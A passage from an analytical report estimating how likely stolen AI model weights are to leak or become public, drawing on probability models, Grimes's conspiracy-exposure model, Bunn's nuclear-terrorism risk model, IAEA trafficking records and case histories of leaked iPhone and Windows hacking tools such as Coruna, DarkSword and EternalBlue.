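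The 54 percent figure gives fair odds for a bet, but it is not the risk in either possible world. An official who learned which world was real would change plans completely. Readers of a report that gave only the 54 percent would not know that the risk differs so much between the two.

### What can be learned from silence

Some of this uncertainty goes away with time, because every year without a release is evidence. If *N* holder-years have passed and the weights have not become public, the chance of that silence was (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting it equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

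*p* = 3/*N*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is a 95 percent upper limit: if the rate were any higher, a silence this long would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be much lower.

Ten holders who have kept the weights secret for five years have 50 holder-years between them, which puts the upper limit on each holder's risk at 6 percent a year. If each holder's risk is at that limit, the series formula gives a 46 percent chance of a release in the coming year. Adding holders lowers the limit for each but leaves more risks to combine, so the limit for the group depends only on how long it has gone without a release. With no other evidence, it would take about 300 years without a release to show that the combined rate is below 1 percent a year.

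The calculation also requires knowing how many holders there are, which outsiders don't. And it works only for public release, since outsiders wouldn't see a leak from one secret holder to another.

A period without a release is more informative when there are definite alternatives to choose between. In the example of the 1 or 39 percent rate, ten careful holders get through a year without a release 90 percent of the time, and ten careless ones 0.7 percent of the time. After one year without a release, the careful case is more than 99 percent likely, and the chance of a release in the next year falls from 54 percent to 10 percent. It falls because the careless case has become unlikely, even though no holder has improved its security.

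This complicates the premise that the risks do not fall with time. A secret that has lasted twenty years is more likely to have careful holders than a randomly chosen new secret. Across many secrets, the rate of release would fall with age even if each holder's own rate were constant, because the badly kept ones would already have come out. A falling rate in historical records is therefore weak evidence that individual holders learn to keep secrets better.

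### Grimes's model of conspiracies

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate such a rate from history, with people in place of holders. He wanted to know whether a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing could have stayed secret. If *N* people know a secret, and each has a probability *p* per year of exposing it on purpose or by accident, his chance of exposure within *t* years is

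*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme for collecting internet users' data, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched Black men with syphilis without treating them; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each case, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the scandal came out, and worked backwards to a minimum value for *p*.

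| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Minimum rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest rate, which favors the conspirators. Even so, for a secret to have less than a 5 percent chance of exposure, it can have at most 2,531 keepers over five years, or 125 over a century. A moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

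Readers found an error in the paper within days. Grimes also considered groups that shrink as their members die, and his curves for these rose and then fell, as if a secret that had come out could become secret again. A commenter called nmrqip (2016) explained in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had put the size of the group at the end of the period into a formula that assumes a constant size. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the product in the exponent with an integral, which adds up the risk year by year as the group shrinks. His main results did not change because they assumed groups of constant size.

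The correction left a smaller problem in place, and Grimes repeated it when he used the model again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). The part of the exponent in square brackets is the probability of at least one exposure in a year, but the equation uses it as a continuous rate. A probability can't exceed 1, so in this model even an infinitely large group takes three years to become 95 percent likely to fail. The ordinary series formula gives 1.8 years for the moon hoax instead of 3.7. The two formulas agree closely for groups of a few thousand, and where they differ, Grimes's version predicts that the secret will last longer.

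The data are a much bigger weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases are too few and that the head counts are guesses. The 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred or even a few dozen knew about the programme. If 300 knew, the minimum rate is a hundred times higher. But all three secrets came out, and a sample of only exposed secrets tends to make *p* too high. Grimes acknowledged this bias but thought his cautious head counts more than made up for it. He may be right, but nobody can check, because secrets that were kept are missing from the record.

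In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes started the clock at Tuskegee in 1947, when penicillin was available and withholding it became plainly unethical, although the deception began in 1932. Counting the full forty years gives a minimum rate of 2.6 in a million, below the figure Grimes had treated as the most generous. Hagen also argues that one person talking is not always enough to expose a conspiracy. Other insiders had raised the alarm about the NSA's spying years before Snowden, to little effect, but Snowden had proof. Hagen still accepts that a larger conspiracy is more likely to come out than a smaller one, other things being equal.

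That last objection weakens the model for conspiracies but not for weights. People can ignore or disbelieve a whistleblower, but if a working copy of a frontier model is on a file-sharing network, they can run it to confirm that it is real. Weights are harder to leak than a scandal, though, because an engineer can expose the theft by telling a newspaper that the state has stolen a model, but has to get the files out to release it.

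Even ignoring these differences, the model does not narrow down a holder's release rate much. An agency where a thousand people have access has a 0.4 percent chance of exposure each year at Grimes's lowest rate and a 22 percent chance at the FBI rate. For ten such agencies, the chance of at least one exposure each year is 4 percent at the lower rate and 91 percent at the higher. The gap between the good and bad cases is even wider than in the earlier example of a 1 or 39 percent rate.

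### Bletchley Park

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read large numbers of German messages, including many enciphered on the Enigma machine. Roughly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations. The British public learned about the codebreaking only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*.

That is 29 years from the end of the war, or about 290,000 person-years, ignoring deaths. The FBI rate predicts about 71 exposures over that period. The lowest of Grimes's rates predicts about 1.2, with a 30 percent chance of none. The Bletchley Park record is therefore compatible with the low rate and rules out the high one, at least for people like its staff. The rule of 3/*N* gives an upper limit of about 10 exposures per million person-years.

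But Bletchley Park is famous because so many people kept quiet for so long, just as Grimes's cases are famous because someone talked, so neither is a random example. The Bletchley staff had also signed wartime secrecy undertakings, and most saw only a small part of the work. A contractor's engineers with a copy of the weights would be under weaker obligations, and any one of them might have access to the whole file.

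The secret had reached the Soviet Union much earlier. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded messages to Moscow during the war. This was like model weights leaking to another holder without a public release. The Soviet Union had gained a secret and, like Britain, had no wish to publish it.

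## Estimates from nuclear material

Nuclear security analysts have worked for decades on a problem very similar to that of stolen weights. They study how the chance that plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) is stolen depends on the number of sites that hold it and how well each site guards it. A nuclear bomb requires one of these materials, and many countries keep one or both at reactors, laboratories and military stores. HEU is uranium with a raised share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The analysts also have thirty years of records of material that got out, which nobody has for model weights.

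### A fixed chance for every site

A simple model gives every site the same chance of theft per year. According to Bunn's *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Roger Avedon used one in his 1997 Stanford doctoral thesis. Edwin Zebrowski's 1984 paper for a congressional hearing instead made the risk proportional to the amount of material.

Avedon's assumption gives the series formula with equal rates. If each site has a one in a thousand chance of theft per year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft in a year is 9.5 percent for a hundred sites and 18 percent for two hundred. At rates this low, doubling the number of sites roughly doubles the risk.

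Bunn, the Harvard analyst who also replied to Sagan about guards, thought this unrealistic because somebody has to attempt a theft, and very few groups both want a nuclear bomb and have any hope of getting one. He put the number of such groups at one or two in 2006, and possibly zero before the late 1980s. If two groups each try to get material every few years, a hundred new sites give them more targets but don't make them try more often.

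The poor security at some sites supports him. Some research reactors that ran on HEU had no more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence, which terrorists could easily have got past. Yet Bunn found no confirmed case of terrorists attacking a nuclear site from outside with the clear aim of stealing material. He called this "something of a puzzle" and suggested that terrorists may not have known which sites had the material, may have feared the enormous search that would follow an open assault, or may not have been ready to build a bomb. A shortage of attempts, rather than good security, seems to have kept thefts down at such sites.

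### Bunn's model

Bunn's model follows a terrorist group from its first decision to the explosion. In any year, the group may make a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one through theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, a black-market purchase, or a gift from a state. Bunn assigned each route a probability of being chosen and a probability of success.

| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
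|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift from a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

One attempt in five therefore yields a weapon or enough material for one. The group then has a 0.4 chance of ending up with a working bomb and, if it does, a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6 percent.

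Bunn assumed two groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year, which makes 0.6 attempts a year on average. The chance of at least one nuclear attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

and over ten years it is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29.

This is the series formula with attempts in place of holders. The fractional exponent, 0.6, does not distort the result. If each group makes either one attempt a year or none, it has a 0.3 × 0.056 = 1.7 percent chance of success each year. Two such groups together have a 3.3 percent chance of at least one success in one year and a 29 percent chance in ten.

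Bunn's printed working contains what look like typing errors, since his answers are right for the inputs he lists. As printed, the sum over the four routes uses 0.5 for the chance that a state will help, where his list has 0.05, and would give 8.1 percent instead of 5.6 percent. The yearly step leaves out a "1 −" and would give 82 percent instead of 3.4 percent.

Another slip affects a conclusion Bunn drew from using the model to compare two policies. In one, better security at nuclear sites halves the chance that outsider and insider thefts succeed. It cuts the chance that black-market purchases succeed by only 40 percent, because it does nothing about material that thieves already have. Groups also make 20 percent fewer attempts because they are less likely to succeed. The four products become 0.02, 0.045, 0.036 and 0.01, the chance of success per attempt falls to 3.1 percent, and the ten-year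 risk falls from 29 percent to 14 percent, as Bunn says.

In the other policy, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed. Bunn reports that the ten-year risk falls threefold, to 9.4 percent. But he applies the 40 percent cut to 0.034, the chance of an attack per year, instead of 0.056, the chance that an attempt succeeds. This has the same effect as applying the cut twice. With the right figure, the ten-year risk is 15 percent, which makes counterterrorism about equal to guarding the sites, not clearly better as it appears from the printed numbers.

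### One plausible set of numbers

Bunn calls his inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers who disagree to try their own. The yearly chance of an attempt, for example, is open to disagreement. He knew of three to six attempts in fifteen years, which for two groups comes to 10 to 20 percent per group per year, but he used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, the ten-year risk would be between 11 and 21 percent.

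Eleven years later, in *Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2017) ran the same model on two sets of inputs and called both plausible. The pessimistic set has two groups and gives a 27 percent chance over ten years. The optimistic set has one group, which tries a third as often and is less likely to succeed at almost every step, and gives 0.78 percent. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of about 35 because the model multiplies the inputs. Bunn considers even the lower figure far too high for an event that could destroy a city.

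Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, argue that nobody can meaningfully put a number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. They call it a "virtual risk", the risk researcher John Adams's term for a danger that people can't perceive directly and that scientists lack the data to measure, such as an invasion by hostile aliens. They point to Bunn's estimate of a 20 percent success rate on the black market, which is based on the experience of two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, neither of which obtained any material.

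Downes and Hobbs report expert estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranging from one in three billion, by the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, by Graham Allison of Harvard. They seem to be unfair to Allison, because Bunn cites the same book by Allison among forecasts for a whole decade. Even odds over ten years would be about 7 percent a year, which is still about 200 million times Mueller's estimate.

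Downes and Hobbs also object to the form of the model. It is an event tree, which engineers use to work out how machines fail, but terrorists, unlike machine parts, adapt to security measures. After airports installed metal detectors there were fewer hijackings, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many people. Bunn acknowledged that terrorists might respond to better security with more people and better weapons, but his formula has no term for this. The model also requires the analyst to enter the chance that a group will choose the black market. That choice depends on the group's whole plan, which the analyst is trying to discover.

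The total seems to be of little use after this, but some of the comparisons still hold. Halving the chance of success per attempt roughly halves the risk whether the starting point is 27 percent or 0.78 percent, so an analyst can compare policies without knowing how large the danger is. The comparison fails if thieves can go elsewhere, because an upgrade at one site may only move the attempt to another. Downes and Hobbs themselves think models like Bunn's are useful for organising an argument and finding where experts disagree. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives quantitative methods a role in assessing specific components of the risk but warns of large uncertainties in the total.

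No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb since 2006, which is further evidence for the lower estimate, though weak. The chance of twenty years without an attack would be 50 percent if the risk were 29 percent per decade, and 98 percent if it were 0.78 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should now give the higher one about a one-in-three chance of being correct.

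### Why the number of sites still matters

Bunn's formula doesn't include the number of sites, but he thinks it still matters. Thieves who can choose a site will go where they expect to succeed, so the risk depends largely on whether any site is weak enough for them, and each additional site raises the chance that one is.

Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a one in ten chance of being careless, independently of the others. Multiplying as in the series formula gives a 27 percent chance that at least one of three holders is careless, 52 percent for seven holders and 88 percent for twenty. A state that shares something with twenty parties should therefore expect at least one to be careless, even if it chooses partners fairly well.

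The effect on the risk of theft depends on how the thieves behave. Suppose a thief succeeds half the time against a careless holder and 1 percent of the time against a careful one. The table gives the chance of at least one theft in a year if one thief makes a single attempt, and if every holder faces a separate attempt. All figures are illustrative.

| Holders | At least one is careless | One thief, who picks at random | One thief, who finds the weakest | A separate thief for every holder |
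|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 6% | 14% | 17% |
| 7 | 52% | 6% | 27% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 6% | 44% | 70% |

A thief who picks at random is no more dangerous when there are more holders. If the thief can find the weakest holder, the risk rises with the number of holders but never above 50 percent, because there is only one attempt and it can fail. The last column uses the series formula, which can go above 50 percent. Bunn's terrorists are somewhere between the second and third columns of percentages, because they look for weak sites but have limited information about which ones are weak.

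The example treats each holder's carelessness as independent of the others', but Bunn expects sites in the same country to have similar security. There are no binding global rules, so sites tend to do what their own country requires. If one rulebook in ten is bad, the chance that at least one of ten agencies is careless is 10 percent if they all follow the same rulebook and 65 percent if each follows a different one.

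Bunn gives two further reasons to prefer fewer sites. A government can afford better protection for each site if it has fewer of them. And the more people have access to the material, the more likely it is that one of them is a thief or could be bribed or blackmailed into becoming one. The amount of material at each site matters much less. A site with enough for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with enough for ten, since a thief needs only one bomb's worth. Bunn's doctoral thesis, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (2007), ranks sites by combining their security with the threat they face and the quantity and quality of their material. It singles out Russia, Pakistan and research reactors that run on HEU as particular dangers.

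### Thieves and insiders

A thief choosing a target will mostly avoid the best-guarded holders, but accidents and dishonest employees can occur at any holder, however well guarded. An accident at one site also doesn't take the place of one that would have happened at another. The series formula therefore fits these risks better.

Most known thefts of nuclear material involved insiders, and the thieves usually had no buyer. Bunn knew of several confirmed thefts by insiders, and none of the successful ones seemed to have been initiated by terrorists. In the known cases where outsiders stole material, insiders had helped them. One such theft was so easy that a Russian military prosecutor remarked that "potatoes were guarded better". Bunn found no case of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium that seemed to involve a real buyer, though he added that thieves with real buyers may be the ones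 the police don't catch.

The number of sites therefore still matters in Bunn's model because of the black market. That route works only if somebody has already stolen material, and an employee at any site could be the thief. Bunn fixes the route's success rate at 20 percent, but it would presumably be higher with more sites and more staff.

Holders of stolen weights would face both kinds of risk. Suppose each holder in the table's example also has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy through an accident or a dishonest employee. With a thief who finds the weakest holder, the combined chance that a copy gets out is 17 percent for three holders and 54 percent for twenty. The thief accounts for most of the risk in both cases, but the risk from accidents and insiders keeps growing with the number of holders after the risk from the thief has levelled off.

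### Recorded thefts and seizures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which someone lost, stole, sold or wrongly disposed of nuclear or other radioactive material. States had reported 4,626 incidents for 1993 to 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Of these, 359, or about 8 percent, had confirmed or likely links to trafficking or malicious use, and in another 1,120 the intent is unclear. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*, most of the rest have an ordinary cause such as careless disposal, and only 14 percent of all the incidents involved nuclear material.

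Very few cases involved material that could be used in a bomb. For 1993 to 2018, IAEA (2019) counted twelve confirmed trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium, plus four with neutron sources that contain some plutonium. A few involved kilograms, but most involved grams. An IAEA official said that none of sixteen confirmed cases involved enough material for even a crude weapon.

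The published counts don't quite agree. The IAEA reported sixteen cases for 1993 to 2005, more than the fourteen it later reported for a longer period. Bunn, citing the agency, gave eighteen in 2006 and about twenty in 2017 from the public record. The agency has presumably reclassified some cases. States report voluntarily, and Bunn says they have declined to confirm some incidents.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how well states guard material they badly want to keep. The number of countries with bomb-usable material fell from about fifty in 1993 to the low twenties in 2018. If it fell evenly between the years with counts, the total is roughly a thousand country-years. Fourteen cases over that total is a rate of 1.4 percent per country per year, and twenty cases would make it 2 percent.

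This is a rate of leaks, not of anything like public release, and it is probably a minimum because it leaves out thefts that nobody noticed or admitted. The record is much better for thefts of enough material for a bomb. If there were none in those thousand country-years, the rule of 3/*N* gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent per country per year. That limit also assumes that somebody would have noticed such a theft, which would be harder to miss than a theft of a few grams, but not impossible.

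The rate of incidents with nuclear material appears to have fallen since the records began, just over a year after the collapse of the Soviet Union left a huge nuclear stock in the hands of badly paid workers. Bunn observed in 2006 that workers who might have hidden stolen material in the 1990s were by then earning a living wage, and that those who had not sold it probably never would. Physics Today reports a long-term decline in incidents, and the IAEA reports that those linked to criminal activity have declined since the early 1990s. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's summary of the 2025 figures, none of the three trafficking cases reported for 2024 involved plutonium or HEU. But the number of countries with the material more than halved in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from better guarding and how much from having fewer places to guard.

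Improvements in security can also be temporary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, scores countries out of 100 on how they protect nuclear material. *What the data shows*, which presents the findings of NTI's 2026 index, gives scores from 92 for Australia to 25 for North Korea. Russia's score has been falling since 2020 and is now 47. The United States' score fell ten points to 66, the largest drop for any country between two editions. Precautions against insiders are especially uneven. Of 50 countries and areas with bomb-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 20 require background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations for staff, and seven require no screening before hiring. The scores rely on public information, so they measure rules better than practice.

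### Removing the material

The surest way to stop a site from losing its material is to remove the material. A country can convert a research reactor to fuel that can't be used in a bomb and send its highly enriched uranium to a state that already guards a large stock. It can also have the uranium diluted until it can't be used in a bomb. Bunn's reasoning supports sending it to an existing large store, because this raises the risk at that store only slightly and eliminates the risk at the original site.

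According to NTI, 52 countries held a kilogram or more of bomb-usable material in 1992, and 32 did in 2012, when it published its first index using that threshold. The number fell to 25 over the next two years as seven countries got rid of all or most of their stock. *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014) lists them as Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam. Progress has since stopped. NTI (2020) counted 22 countries, and at least 22 still held that much in 2026.

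Hungary, the Czech Republic and Austria all ranked in the top five of NTI's 2012 index, and all three were among the countries that cleared out their stocks over the next two years. NTI recommended eliminating the material in as many states as possible, not only in those with the worst security. This raises a question about the weakest-link model. When NTI launched the index, its co-chairman Sam Nunn, a former US senator, said that global nuclear security was "only as strong as the weakest link in the chain". If that were literally true, removing material from a well-guarded country would achieve nothing.

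That advice is sound if insiders and accidents can cause a loss anywhere, as the record suggests. A high national score also doesn't guarantee that every reactor in the country is well run. But removing a good holder brings little benefit, and governments probably began with such countries partly because they were willing. In the example where each holder has a one-in-ten chance of being careless, going from 52 holders to 22 lowers the chance that at least one is careless only from 99.6 percent to 90 percent, while going from three to two lowers it from 27 percent to 19 percent. When there are many holders, removing some at random does little to stop a thief who looks for the weakest. Removing the careless ones helps much more, if anyone can tell which they are.

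The number of places holding nuclear material is a better guide to the risk of theft than the total weight. According to NTI, the world has more than 1,254 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), enough for over 50,000 weapons. The total has fallen by 6 percent since 2023, although the combined stocks of Belgium, Germany, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia grew by more than five tonnes. NTI puts the amount needed for one bomb at about 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium. By Bunn's reasoning, 25 kilograms at a poorly guarded university would be more worrying than a tonne in a military vault, although a few grams at the university could be less worrying.

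### Material and information

All these methods rely on properties of uranium and plutonium that a file doesn't have. A holder that gives away half its uranium has half left. Transfers don't change the total, and a bomb uses the material up. A thief also needs a minimum amount to build a bomb, so most of the recorded leaks were too small to matter by themselves.

Owners of nuclear material can weigh it to check whether any is missing, though the check isn't perfect. NTI found that India, Israel and North Korea don't require nuclear facilities to keep inventory records. Bunn warned that insiders at a plant that processes a lot of material could take a little at a time without anyone noticing. A careful operator can still take inventory, but this wouldn't reveal that a file had been copied, because the original would still be there.

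Police can also recover stolen material, which leaves the thief without it. Each of the twenty or so documented seizures ended a leak completely. Recovery is much harder than guarding the material, and Bunn writes that the problem of finding it multiplies "a thousandfold" once it has left the site. States have reported some 400 thefts of radioactive material in transit since 1993, mostly of material that nobody could make into a bomb, and in about 240 of them the material is still missing. But recovery is possible, and removing material from a country works for the same reason, which is that the former holder no longer has it. When a country ships out its last kilogram of HEU, inspectors can confirm that the reactor hall is empty, whereas nobody can confirm that a former holder of a file has no other copy.

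The nuclear record therefore covers leaks that don't multiply, and it contains nothing equivalent to public release. The closest nuclear case to a theft of model weights involves designs rather than material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a smuggling network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a nuclear bomb, based on a 1960s Chinese design that Khan had obtained through Pakistan's weapons programme. When Libya gave up its programme at the end of 2003, it handed the plans to American, British and IAEA officials.

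The design remained in circulation after the papers were taken out of Libya. Investigators later found bomb designs in computer files belonging to members of the network, including the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers. Some of the files described a smaller and more advanced weapon than the one Libya had plans for. Inspectors couldn't establish who else had copies. As far as outsiders know, the designs never became public, even though they leaked repeatedly, passing through several states and a group of businessmen. It helped that the holders had little reason to give away something they could sell or use, and that a design is useless to anyone without uranium or plutonium.

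The Swiss government had the Tinner files destroyed in 2007. A little over a year later, copies of some of them turned up in the federal prosecutors' archive.

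## The record of stolen hacking tools

Unlike the Tinners' bomb designs, hacking tools are useful to anyone with a computer, and the agencies and companies that make them have been losing copies for at least ten years. The most valuable are *exploits*, pieces of code that use a software flaw to break into a system. A *zero-day exploit* uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so there is no fix.

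Security companies can sometimes trace an exploit from one holder to the next because they find the same code used against different victims. A few of these chains of holders now have dates for several links. They are the closest real counterparts to the hypothetical chain from a laboratory to a proxy group.

### Coruna

In February 2025, Google's security researchers captured parts of an iPhone hacking kit that a customer of a surveillance company was using against a few chosen targets. Such companies sell spying software, mostly to governments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that the researchers next found the kit that summer on hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of local shops and industrial suppliers, where a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a very large set of fake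 finance websites, where it stole cryptocurrency. The kit, which its developers called Coruna, contained 23 exploits and worked on iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Each successive user exposed the kit to more people. The surveillance customer attacked specific individuals. The Russian group infected selected iPhones in one geographical area, and the criminals sent the kit to any iPhone that opened one of their pages, anywhere in the world. At least once, the criminals used the developers' debugging version, which had the exploits' internal names in plain text, and Google learned the kit's name from it.

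Google's researchers say it is unclear how the Coruna kit moved between users, but they think its spread suggests "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". According to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), Apple had already fixed all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna using them, so the kit worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them.

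The evidence on who built Coruna is suggestive but incomplete. The code has extensive comments in native English. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole of the phone-security company iVerify, who told WIRED that it resembled modules that others have publicly attributed to the US government. It also quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the US defence contractor L3Harris said that Trenchant, the company's hacking division, had developed Coruna at least in part. Both spoke anonymously, so the link to Trenchant is still only a press report. Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* points out that nobody has established how the kit got out.

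It isn't clear which of the transfers were leaks. If the surveillance company had the developer's permission to sell Coruna, its customer was a lawful holder, and the first leak probably came when the Russian group got a copy. If the company had bought it from a thief, the first leak happened before Google first saw Coruna. Coruna had at least four holders by the end of 2025, counting the developer, and perhaps several more if brokers handled the sales.

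### The general manager at Trenchant

Trenchant certainly lost other tools. The thief was its general manager, Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 87 months in prison the following February. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government. His employer had meant to sell the software only to the US government and selected allies.

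Williams signed several written contracts with the broker, which promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, including periodic payments for continued support. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) dates the first thefts to 2022 and identifies the broker as Operation Zero, which says it sells to buyers outside NATO. When Trenchant began to suspect a leak, it put Williams in charge of the investigation. He fired a researcher, who later told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat and had no access to the exploits he was accused of leaking. An outsider judging Trenchant's security by its procedures would have counted the investigation in its favour.

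The company suffered a leak, possibly eight separate ones, when Williams stole the eight components, but nobody has reported that they became public. He sold them to a firm that resells such tools and keeps its customer list secret. Some of the components may have ended up in Coruna, since Williams was stealing exploits while Coruna's newest ones were still fresh. That timing is weak evidence, and the Department of Justice has not said which exploits he sold.

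### DarkSword

A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, had several users at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) dates the first sighting to early November 2025, when an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat page. Later that month a Turkish surveillance company, PARS Defense, was using it in Turkey, and in January 2026 another of that company's customers used it in Malaysia. By December 2025, the Russian group that had used Coruna was using DarkSword against visitors to Ukrainian websites. Google thought other surveillance companies or hackers probably had it too.

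Some users were far more careful than others. PARS Defense encrypted the exploits on their way to the victim's phone and disguised some of the code. The Russian group did neither, and a comment in its files suggests it did not know whether one of the settings was necessary. iVerify (2026) found the group's code "unobfuscated, unprotected and easily accessible", with the developer's English instructions still in it.

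Google, iVerify and Lookout published their findings on DarkSword on 18 March 2026. On 23 March, TechCrunch reported that someone had posted a newer version on GitHub, a website for sharing code, which made it a public release in the strict sense. *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Kit Newer Version Leaks on GitHub* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Google agreed with iVerify's assessment of the files, which needed little more than copying to a server to work.

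Nobody has confirmed where the person who posted DarkSword got the copy. According to Tom's Guide's *'Darksword' exploit just went global*, the leaker seems to have captured it from a live attack. Two other findings fit this. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026), in *Three lessons from DarkSword*, found that the posted files were a development version full of debugging messages, with comments in Russian. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported in *What Is DarkSword?* that it had found copies still containing the address of a server Google had listed as the Russian group's. The most likely explanation is that somebody saved the files from a website that group had hacked. In that case the release came through the least careful of the known holders, without anyone having to break into its computers or bribe its staff.

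All six flaws that DarkSword exploits already had fixes by then, but people are slow to update. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reported that up to a quarter of iPhones were still running the affected generation of software. By 30 July 2026, Censys had counted at least seven unrelated operators, and probably eight. The count may include some of the original users, and Censys treats its scan results as a minimum because servers come and go quickly. Of seven servers running one of the control panels that day, five had not been running it a week earlier, though the panel had not changed.

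Criminals then found ways to reach far more phones. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online adverts and infected vulnerable iPhones when their owners tapped the adverts. Between May and November 2026, Roshan and Stein linked more than 480 advertising domains to the operation, with targets in over 47 countries. It chose among four kits according to the phone's software: Coruna, DarkSword and two newer ones, one of which reused part of DarkSword. In mid-November, one of the operation's servers left its source code exposed, so outsiders could copy it.

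A study that iVerify published the same month gives some idea of the effect. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* that iVerify found about one infection in every 935 scans by its private customers, and that three quarters of the infections came from criminal campaigns using Coruna and DarkSword. People who pay to have their phones checked are not typical iPhone owners, so the infection rate may not apply to everyone. The criminal share is still striking for tools that cost millions of dollars to develop and that only spies were using two years earlier.

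### EternalBlue

The most costly case involved EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had used it for more than five years, according to a 2017 report in the *Washington Post*. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had the agency's hacking tools, published some as a sample and offered to auction the rest. It found few bidders. On 14 April 2017 it published a large set of Windows tools, including EternalBlue, for anyone to download.

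Microsoft had issued a fix a month before, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May hackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away. NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

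The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Prosecutors have publicly charged nobody with the theft, though in unrelated cases they convicted a contractor and an employee of taking NSA files home. The CIA also lost a collection at about the same time. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, copied it in 2016 and gave it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing in March 2017. WikiLeaks published mostly documents, along with source code for a few tools. A court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison in 2024 for this and other crimes.

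### Companies that work for states

In July 2015 an intruder broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments, and posted about 400 gigabytes of its files. They included the software's source code, the customer list and several exploits unknown to the affected software's makers. Within days, criminals were using one of the exploits, which targeted Adobe's Flash Player. The company's emails showed that in 2013 it had paid a freelance researcher $45,000 for an exploit on non-exclusive terms, which meant he could sell it again. Hacking Team therefore could not have known how many other parties had it.

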